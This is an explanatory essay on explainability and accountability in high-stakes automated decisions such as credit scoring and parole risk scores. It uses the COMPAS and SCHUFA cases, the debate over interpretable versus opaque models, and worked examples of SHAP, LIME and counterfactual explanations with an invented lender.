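# Explainability and accountability in high-stakes automated decisions

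## Opaque decisions and what it means to answer for them

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out and understand how an automated system arrived at a result. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, and the other can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, observes that people often equate accountability with transparency, and transparency with explainability.

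Whether that equation holds matters most for high-stakes decisions, which seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income or access to essential services. Lenders use automated systems to choose borrowers, parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend, and hospitals use them to recommend treatments. The decision-maker is the person or organisation that uses such a system to decide and can be asked to answer for the result. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about.

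### From data to score to decision

A typical system works in two steps. A *model*, a formula or procedure that developers have fitted to records of past cases, turns facts about a person into a numerical score. A *threshold*, a cut-off picked by the decision-maker, then turns the score into a yes or a no. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in credit. The model uses facts such as income, employment status, existing debt and credit history to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender turns down anyone whose score exceeds the threshold.

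The score is an estimate, and later repayments can show how good it was. The threshold is a matter of policy, so a lender that grows more cautious can move it and refuse more people without changing the model. Tajouri and colleagues point out that most "decision systems" only produce a recommendation, which a loan officer or an official may follow or ignore. A recommendation can affect the applicant just as seriously as an automated decision.

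Human choices go into the model as well. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) adopts a classification from Solon Barocas and colleagues. Some software applies rules that officials have already written, such as those on who qualifies for welfare. Automated grading systems reproduce the pattern of past human decisions. Predictive policing systems derive a rule from the data, but only after somebody has chosen the target that the rule should predict. Credit scoring usually works this way too, with repayment as the target.

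The arithmetic is easier to see with numbers. The following lender is invented, and so are all its figures. It approves a loan when the estimated probability of repayment, p, exceeds 0.80. (Here a high number is good for the applicant, since p measures repayment and not default.) It calculates p in two lines:

z = −1.0 + 0.8 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 2.0 × debt ratio + 0.1 × years at current address

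p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The debt ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. The first line multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The sum, z, can be any number, so the second line converts it to a value p between 0 and 1. A z of zero gives a p of 0.50, and larger values of z bring p closer to 1. Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression.

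One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, so her income enters as 3.0. Her debt ratio is 0.40 and she has lived at her address for 1 year. This gives z = −1.0 + 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.7 and p = 0.67. Because p is below 0.80, the lender refuses the loan.

### Three sources of opacity

A decision process is opaque when the relevant people cannot know or understand the basis for its decisions. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge among people who do not write code, and the opacity that machine-learning algorithms produce at scale.

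All three could affect the refused applicant. The lender might treat its weights as a trade secret, so she has no access to them. Or it might print both lines of the formula on the refusal letter, which would hardly help her if she hasn't used an exponential since school. Or it might replace the formula with a neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of nonlinear transformations. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that the size and complexity of such networks make their inner workings hard to follow. An engineer can see every number in the network and still be unable to say how they combine to give 0.67.

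Burrell separated these forms of opacity because they call for different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for missing technical knowledge, but neither helps much with a model that even the adviser cannot understand. The forms can also occur together, so a company that discloses a secret model may find that nobody can understand it.

The phrase "black box" blurs these distinctions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. A simple formula can therefore be a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

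Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know the reason for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank could find out why it refused a loan but does not tell the customer, "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know either, and "deep" when the analysts could not possibly know. This classification is useful because it specifies to whom a decision is opaque. However, it groups customers who were not told the reason with customers who would not have understood it, and the two need different help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* extends Burrell's list to obstacles outside the model, such as standards bodies that translate legal norms into technical ones and companies that regulate themselves. These obstacles matter more for the supervision of AI developers than for a refused loan.

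The German credit bureau SCHUFA has made its scoring less secretive. Most German banks, landlords and phone companies rely on its reports, and it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Critics had long called the bureau's methods opaque, and its old score drew on 250 criteria, as IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reported. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score, which it says runs from 100 to 999 and uses twelve criteria, each worth a certain number of points that a consumer can add up by hand. Consumers and companies now see the same score.

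### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

When a model's complexity makes its decisions opaque, a decision-maker can instead use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output. Alternatively, it can keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, does not give interpretability a single definition, because what counts as simple varies by field. She says that developers of an interpretable model have usually restricted its form to make it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the domain. For tabular data, developers often limit the number of inputs, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Interpretable models range from those in which a reader can see every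 interaction to those with only one or two constraints, such as a rule that the estimated risk may never fall as the number of missed payments rises.

The invented lender's formula is highly transparent because it has only three inputs and anyone with a calculator can check the result. But whether a model is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it. Górski counts logistic regression among the inherently understandable models, but notes that understanding it takes some expertise. He also reports that banks tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough, and that they value the simplicity mainly because it helps their own staff improve the model. Helping customers is a much less important reason. A bank can therefore use an interpretable model for years without its applicants understanding its decisions any better.

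A post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model. In its most common form, Rudin writes, it is a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. The second model might be a short formula that gives roughly the same answers as a neural network for applicants similar to the one who complained. Because the match is only approximate, the second model can differ from the one that produced the score. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Tajouri and colleagues accordingly regard explanations that come with a model's design as typically more accurate.

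### "What produced this decision?" and "was it right?"

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may be asking two different questions, each of which needs a different kind of answer.

A **causal account** is a statement of what produced a decision, including which changes to the inputs or the model would have changed it.

A **justification** is a showing that a decision, or the rule behind it, rests on good and permitted grounds.

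Müller gives the example of a rejected credit-card application, where someone who asks "why?" wants more than causes: "we are looking for a justification in terms of reasons". Kolářová and Schmude draw the same line between descriptive explanations, which tell people how an outcome came about, and normative ones, which tell them why it is supposed to be right. Górski identifies this with an old distinction in the philosophy of science, between the context in which someone reaches a conclusion and the context in which they defend it. In a credit case, he would expect a justification to contain the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument connecting them.

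Tajouri and colleagues, drawing on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, argue that a justification must win its recipient's reasoned acceptance to succeed. The definition above does not require acceptance. There is a case for leaving it out, because a disappointed applicant may reject good grounds and a trusting one may accept bad grounds that the bank has worded well. But if a justification never persuades anyone it concerns, its author should suspect a problem with it.

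The complaints about SCHUFA's new score raise both questions at once. Between March and May 2026, the German consumer advice centres collected reports from people whose scores had dropped, and vzbv analysed them. Several objected that moving home or switching to a cheaper provider counted against them. One man from Hesse wanted to know what his flat had to do with his finances. He can see from the published points how much his last move lowered his score, but not whether a move should count. The bureau might reply that people who have moved recently default more often. That would be a partial answer, but he could still ask whether it is a fair reason to mark down someone who moved for a job.

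Other people in the same collection could not work out which factors had lowered their score, or got only general replies when they asked, so even after publication some still lacked an explanation. The advice centres had picked out particularly striking cases, and vzbv warns that these do not show how common such complaints are. They do show that knowing what lowered a score does not settle whether the rule behind it is justified, since a bad rule can be explained as exactly as a good one.

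### Accountability as a relation

The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* by Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration. He defines it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum* in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. He proposed this narrow meaning because people used the word for anything from efficiency to integrity, and he complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

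The actor and the forum can each be a person or an organisation. A forum might be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office, and the obligation can be legal or customary. For the refused loan, the actor is the lender, and the forum could be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman.

Scholars have argued over whether accountability must include consequences or whether reporting and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because, in his view, the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still get people redress. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since publishing information helps a forum do its work but does not guarantee that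 any particular forum will examine it. By this standard, SCHUFA's list of twelve criteria contributes to accountability but does not yet amount to it.

Johnson applies the definition to algorithms and finds that an algorithm cannot be the actor because it has no obligations, cannot respond to interrogation and cannot face consequences. The actors are the people and organisations that design and use it. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) also starts from Bovens's definition and agrees that AI systems lack the legal personhood to be real actors. It treats a language model as a "proxy actor" when auditing the reasons the model gives, but presents this as a research method, not a claim about moral agency.

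Johnson also objects that Bovens's definition describes established practices, in which both sides already believe that the actor owes an explanation. Taken literally, it would seem to excuse a lender that sincerely thinks it owes nobody an explanation. She therefore treats accountability as a social practice that can be more or less developed, in which persistent demands for an explanation help create the duty to give one. She thinks accountability for algorithms is still at an early stage.

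### Where a causal account could help

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who divides accountability into three tasks: establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility; formulating and applying standards of conduct; and building the capacity to sanction. A causal account of a model's decision clearly helps establish the facts. How much does it help with the rest?

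Transparency helps most with the duty to explain. A hypothetical lender could give a regulator its model's weights, the applicant's data and the threshold, and the regulator could reproduce the refusal exactly. The regulator could also ask whether the income figure was correct, who chose the 0.80 threshold, and on what evidence.

A causal account helps only indirectly with the duty to justify a decision, because it can help check whether the decision followed a norm but can't supply the norm. If the lender says it never considers nationality, for example, a causal account can show whether the model uses nationality as an input, and so can expose a false defence. Kolářová and Schmude describe descriptive information as the record that backs up a claim to have followed a norm.

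The same goes for judgment, which Johnson illustrates with a collapsed bridge. Investigators find that a particular beam failed, but they still have to ask whether it was flawed when it left the factory, whether the designers specified the wrong dimensions, whether the builders installed it badly, or whether somebody allowed too much weight onto the bridge. Each possibility involves a different standard and a different party who should have met it. Bridge engineers have such standards, but Johnson finds that those for the design and use of algorithms are mostly missing or too vague for public use. Without a standard, a forum can do little with even a perfect account of the cause.

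A causal account of a decision can help a forum decide who should bear the consequences. If a wrong entry in a credit file caused a loan refusal, the complaint may belong with the bureau that supplied the data, whereas a complaint about a refusal caused by the approval threshold belongs with the lender. But the power to order a correction, a fine or a fresh decision has to come from a law, a contract or an institution with authority over the bureau or lender.

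## Why opaque models are avoided in high-stakes decisions

A court or regulator can use a causal explanation of a decision only if it accurately describes the model behind that decision. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models are often inaccurate, and that most high-stakes decisions do not need an opaque model. Her opponents, many of whom write about medicine, reply that people can trust a well-tested model even if no one understands it.

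### The limits of an explanation added afterwards

Rudin begins with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Suppose a lender uses a neural network and explains it with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model made the same calculation for every possible applicant, the lender could use it instead of the network. If the lender still needs the network, the two models must differ for some applicants, and the explanations those applicants receive will be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

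Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Race had a large weight in the formula, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the analysis and got the same large weight. But the formula assumed that the score changes linearly with age, and they found evidence that it does not. When they subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, adding race to the other inputs only reduced their best model's typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. Since race correlates with age and criminal record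 in these data, it can have a large weight in a formula that closely matches a model's scores even if the model doesn't use race. Rudin, Wang and Coker could not see inside COMPAS either, so their account of it is also a conjecture.

The faithfulness argument works well against stand-in models but is weaker against statements about a single case, which can be exactly true while leaving out most of the model. The invented lender from the previous section could truthfully tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with a monthly income of 3,900 euros and everything else unchanged. That statement could not replace the formula. Rudin allows for something similar when she notes that a lender with hundreds of refusal rules need only show a client the one that applied. Whether explanations of a neural network can be this exact depends on the method, so researchers have to test each one.

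### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Rudin also argues that opaque models hide mistakes in the data. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version of COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10, with 8 and above labelled high risk. Some questions are about the person's family and friends, such as whether a parent has ever been to jail. Northpointe (now Equivant), which sells COMPAS, keeps the calculation secret.

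Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead. When he went before New York's parole board in July 2016, more than two decades later, he had a clean disciplinary record for the past ten years and a job and a home waiting for him. The board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to from prison, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

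Question 19 on the New York form asks the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" A prison employee had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez. He could not find out directly whether this affected his score, because Northpointe treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so he compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man had a "yes" that an evaluator later changed to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1.

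That September a prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer needed changing, but nobody issued a new score. He filed a grievance without success. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the old score, told the commissioners that it did not represent who he was, and won parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

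Rudin and colleagues argue that the case shows a person needs to see the scoring formula as well as the inputs. The other prisoner's drop from 8 to 1 was strong evidence, but it did not prove how the error had affected Rodríguez's own score. With a published formula, he could have recalculated his score in front of the board.

The obstacle here, though, was secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if Northpointe published it, so the case supports her objection to trade secrets more than her objection to neural networks. It also involved an ordinary administrative failure, since the official accepted that the answer was wrong but nobody reran the score. In 2023 the New York board was still using a version of COMPAS, and the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its lack of transparency in an op-ed that Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) summarised.

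If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 137 answers is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. Only about 40% of the 137-answer questionnaires would have two or more errors, so Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that a 1% error rate could put several errors on almost every questionnaire.

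Simple models do not prevent data-entry errors. In one reported case in California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and he was released before trial and murdered a bystander. When a model has only a few inputs, each one can matter a great deal. But with a simple model, a judge or defendant who checks the form has a better chance of noticing the mistake and can work out what it changed.

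### A three-rule list that matches COMPAS

The secrecy would be easier to defend if COMPAS predicted better than anything public. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared it with very simple models, using the data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had released. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises this quantity:

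(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, the program accepts another rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them could beat the best one so far. When it finishes, it can certify that no list of this kind does better on the data it learned from. To predict who would be arrested again within two years, it produced this list:

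1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, and repeatedly built a list from nine and tested it on the tenth. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, a negligible difference given standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 points. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports similar figures on the COMPAS data: 65% for COMPAS, 68% for a logistic regression, and 64% for human participants who were told after each guess whether they were right.

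All of these methods are wrong about a third of the time. The records may contain little more that any model could use. If so, it is not surprising that simple and complex models perform equally well, and the same may not hold for tasks with more informative data.

The list's most questionable feature is also visible in its first line, which counts being male against a young defendant. The defendant in State v. Loomis, a Wisconsin sentencing case, could not find out how COMPAS weighed his sex. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their models to make policy, partly because the models do not account for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

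### Why a simple model is often available

A single tie could be luck, but Rudin offers a general reason to expect more of them. Take the most accurate model anyone can find for a dataset, f*, and collect every model whose error is at most a small margin, ε, above it:

R = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

Because any dataset is finite, many different formulas can fit it about equally well. She calls the collection of these formulas the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. She suspects that the set is often large, since quite different algorithms tend to perform similarly on the same data. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

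Rudin argues only that the set of equally accurate models is likely to contain a simple one. The set might be small if the data are plentiful and the pattern is intricate. Even if it contains a simple model, finding that model can take heavy computation and expertise that many organisations lack. A large set also has a drawback, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, who may then have grounds for complaint.

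Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already means something, such as income or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let her team find and correct errors in the data. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability.

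Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in this area. Her group built a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training pictures. It identifies a bird by adding up how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples of each species, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. A viewer can see which examples the network relied on, but a deep network still computes the resemblance, so the model is less interpretable than a list of rules that a judge could memorise.

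The gap remains widest for free text. Very large neural networks now handle text best, and Rudin's essay offers no interpretable model that performs comparably. The studies Buijsman cites are too old to settle the question for current language models. A decision-maker can sometimes avoid the problem by having staff first turn documents into a table of relevant facts, but the model then cannot use any information the table leaves out.

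Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes task that needed a fully opaque model, and she proposes making sellers prove the need. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule would fit the uneven evidence better, since the reports would show any accuracy gained by using a black box for each task.

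### The case for accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should prefer an accurate opaque model to a less accurate interpretable one. People expect a structural engineer to explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the relevant causes very well, but doctors often lack that kind of knowledge. Relying on evidence of benefit, they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

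Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed it was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a theory. A hospital that picks a simpler but less accurate model exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London called a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice", a charge that *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to.

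Buijsman describes two related defences of opaque models. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may rely on a system if it comes from a reliable process, and they include expert knowledge in their test of reliability. A program that inferred criminality from faces would fail this test no matter how well it scored, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without understanding the model.

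In a well-known case, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London replies that the network was right about patients who received the usual care, and that using it for a different purpose would be the mistake. On this view, hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which they have tested it. This advice is sound, but someone has to notice when the intended task differs from the tested one, which is easier with a readable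 model.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) provide an example of the kind of evidence London describes. Their trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two screening procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI software determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot possible cancers.

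| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced after screening missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Based on the first and third rows, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The trial's main measure was the rate of missed cancers, which with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

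Establishing these results did not require knowing how the software assessed a scan, which is London's point. But the trial is limited as evidence for using opaque models. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the results reflect the work of both radiologists and software. Gommers and colleagues also did not test an interpretable model, so the trial can't show whether one would have found as many cancers.

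### Who needs the explanation?

The philosopher Scott Robbins, also writing in 2019, argued that people owe explanations for decisions, not for technologies. The same type of neural network can sort holiday photographs, which needs no explanation, or refuse someone a loan, which needs one. The applicant is owed a reason because of how the refusal affects her, and she would be owed one just as much if a clerk had refused her. A rule that every AI system must be explainable would therefore burden harmless uses and overlook unexplained human decisions.

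On this view, a doctor could use opaque software and still explain the decision. Buijsman gives the example of a system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not predict whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the software.

Buijsman argues that when software recommends the decision itself, the person who receives the recommendation needs an explanation too. An accurate system improves results only if people know when to follow it, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed, so they got only 53.9% right, slightly less than people working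 alone, who got 55.5%. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with help from AI. Those given an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those given a 75% accurate one.

Buijsman has less evidence that explanations would solve this problem. He acknowledges that common kinds, such as scores for the importance of each input, have made little or no difference in most experiments. He thinks they failed because they did not give people real understanding of the system. In a few studies, explanations designed for the particular task did make people less likely to follow bad advice. He also accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that improves the final results despite these difficulties. The Swedish trial is a good example because it measured what radiologists and software achieved together.

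### Which settings favour which side

The argument from accuracy is strongest where decision-makers can find out whether they were right. Breast screening comes close, because women whose scans look suspicious have further tests and most cancers that screening missed are soon diagnosed. The Swedish trial counted those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Parole boards and lenders learn what happened to the people they approved, but nobody finds out whether a prisoner who was refused parole would have reoffended, or whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Their accuracy figures are therefore least informative about wrongful refusals, which are the mistakes that the people being assessed are most likely to complain about.

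Quick feedback matters because a model can get worse after its makers have tested it. Rudin notes that a medical model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A screening programme that counts its missed cancers could detect such a drop within a few years. A mortgage lender might wait much longer to see defaults, but a readable model would at least let the lender's staff check in the meantime whether the rules still made sense.

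Some decisions require reasons, no matter how accurate they are. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explainability. Buijsman describes a health insurer that makes a similar distinction. Its software can approve a claim by itself, but an employee examines every other claim without AI assistance and can give the reasons for any refusal.

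Louisiana, by contrast, has a new parole law that lets a risk score called TIGER keep thousands of prisoners from early release, according to ProPublica. ProPublica also reports that the score uses factors prisoners cannot change and ignores their efforts at rehabilitation. One prisoner, Calvin Alexander, thought he had done everything the parole board had asked of him. Even if the score were perfectly accurate, it would not give him a reason why none of that should count.

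## How causal accounts of a model's decision are produced

A decision-maker that keeps an opaque model can still investigate what produced a particular decision. With Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual search, the investigator alters the model's inputs and records how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Other methods alter the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. All of these methods can yield true statements about a decision, but they answer different questions, and the person who receives an explanation may not know which question it answers.

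### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their version, SHAP, on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation needs the model, the applicant's data and a baseline, which is a person or group to compare her with. It starts from the baseline's score, swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score moves at each step. Since the order of the swaps can matter, it averages over every possible order. The attribution for input i is

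φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

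The applicant whom the invented lender refused had a z of 0.7. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 3.5 (thousand euros a month), a debt ratio of 0.30 and 6 years at the same address. That gives a z of 1.8 and an approval. Because the formula for z only adds up weighted inputs, the order of the swaps makes no difference, and each attribution is the weight times her distance from the average:

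- income: 0.8 × (3.0 − 3.5) = −0.4
- debt ratio: −2.0 × (0.40 − 0.30) = −0.2
- years at address: 0.1 × (1 − 6) = −0.5

They sum to −1.1, the drop from 1.8 to 0.7. Order does matter for the probability of repayment, because the lender's second formula is a curve. Swapping in her income first takes 5.6 percentage points off the average applicant's probability, and swapping it in last takes off 8.2. The Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 6.9 points.

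The choice of baseline can matter far more. If we compare her instead with someone who only just got a loan, with an income of 3.4, a debt ratio of 0.20 and 1 year at the address (z = 1.42), the attributions become −0.32 for income, −0.40 for debt and 0 for the address, which was previously the largest factor. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the first breaks down how she fell short of the average applicant's score, and the second how she fell short of the score of someone who barely passed.

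### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a single prediction with a small stand-in model that only has to be accurate near that case. Their program, LIME, makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble her closely. It then looks for the simple formula g that minimises

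Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, x′ is an altered copy, π is the weight for closeness and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The output is a short list of inputs with a coefficient for each. The user decides how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and so how large a neighbourhood the formula has to fit.

In a very small neighbourhood of the refused applicant, the coefficient for income would be about 1.8 percentage points for every extra €100 a month. That is accurate for small raises, but if she extended the line to the 0.80 threshold, she would conclude that she needed about €3,740. The lender's real formula gives 0.785 at that income, so she would be refused again. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest telling the user how well the stand-in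 fits.

In one of their examples, they trained a model to sort internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it got 94% right on posts it had not seen. LIME revealed a reason to distrust the model that the accuracy figure did not show. The model was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

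### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to come out differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by searching for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output is far from the desired output, y′, and the second is large when x′ is far from the person's real data, x. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested distance, d, is the sum of the changes to all the inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

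The threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a z of 1.386, so the refused applicant is short by 0.686. She could make that up in any of three ways:

| Input | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Value that reaches the threshold, with the other inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €3,500 | −0.4 | about €3,860 |
| Debt ratio | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.2 | about 0.057 |
| Years at address | 1 | 6 | −0.5 | about 7.9 |

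The table also shows that a feature can have a large attribution even if a counterfactual change to it would not alter the decision. Time at the address has the largest attribution, but raising it to the average would not get her the loan. An average income or an average debt ratio would not get her the loan either.

All three counterfactuals are true, so someone has to choose which to report. Using a formula to find the nearest one still requires someone to choose the formula. If the lender used unscaled squared distance, the nearest approved applicant would have a debt ratio of about 0.105, an extra €118 a month and five more days at her address, because any change to a number between 0 and 1 adds little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with data on law students, where race was coded as 0 or 1 but the unscaled search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

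Because the lender chooses which counterfactual to give, it can avoid discussing why it penalises people for moving by telling every applicant about income, without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies this freedom to choose among valid counterfactuals as an opportunity for manipulation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for judging a counterfactual beyond checking that it changes the decision. It recommends generating several and discarding any that others beat on the chosen criteria, though a person may still have to weigh the criteria against each other to choose among the rest.

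A counterfactual explanation describes only some of the ways a decision could have changed, so if it doesn't mention an input, that is weak evidence that the input had no effect. Wachter and colleagues point out that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

People may also read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a loan applicant who assumes that a higher income than the advice specifies would also get her approved, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. A higher income always helps under the invented lender's formula, but a complex model might approve her at €3,860 and refuse her at €4,200.

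### Causes of the score and causes in the world

Each counterfactual in the table changes one input and holds the other two fixed, which can produce unrealistic cases. The applicant spends €1,200 a month on debt payments, 40% of her income. If her income rose to €3,860 and her payments stayed the same, her debt ratio would fall to 0.31. To keep it at 0.40, as the counterfactual assumes, she would have to raise her payments to about €1,540. If she lets the ratio fall, she reaches the threshold at an income of about €3,675. But if she has to move house for the better-paid job, her years at the address drop to zero and she needs about €3,780.

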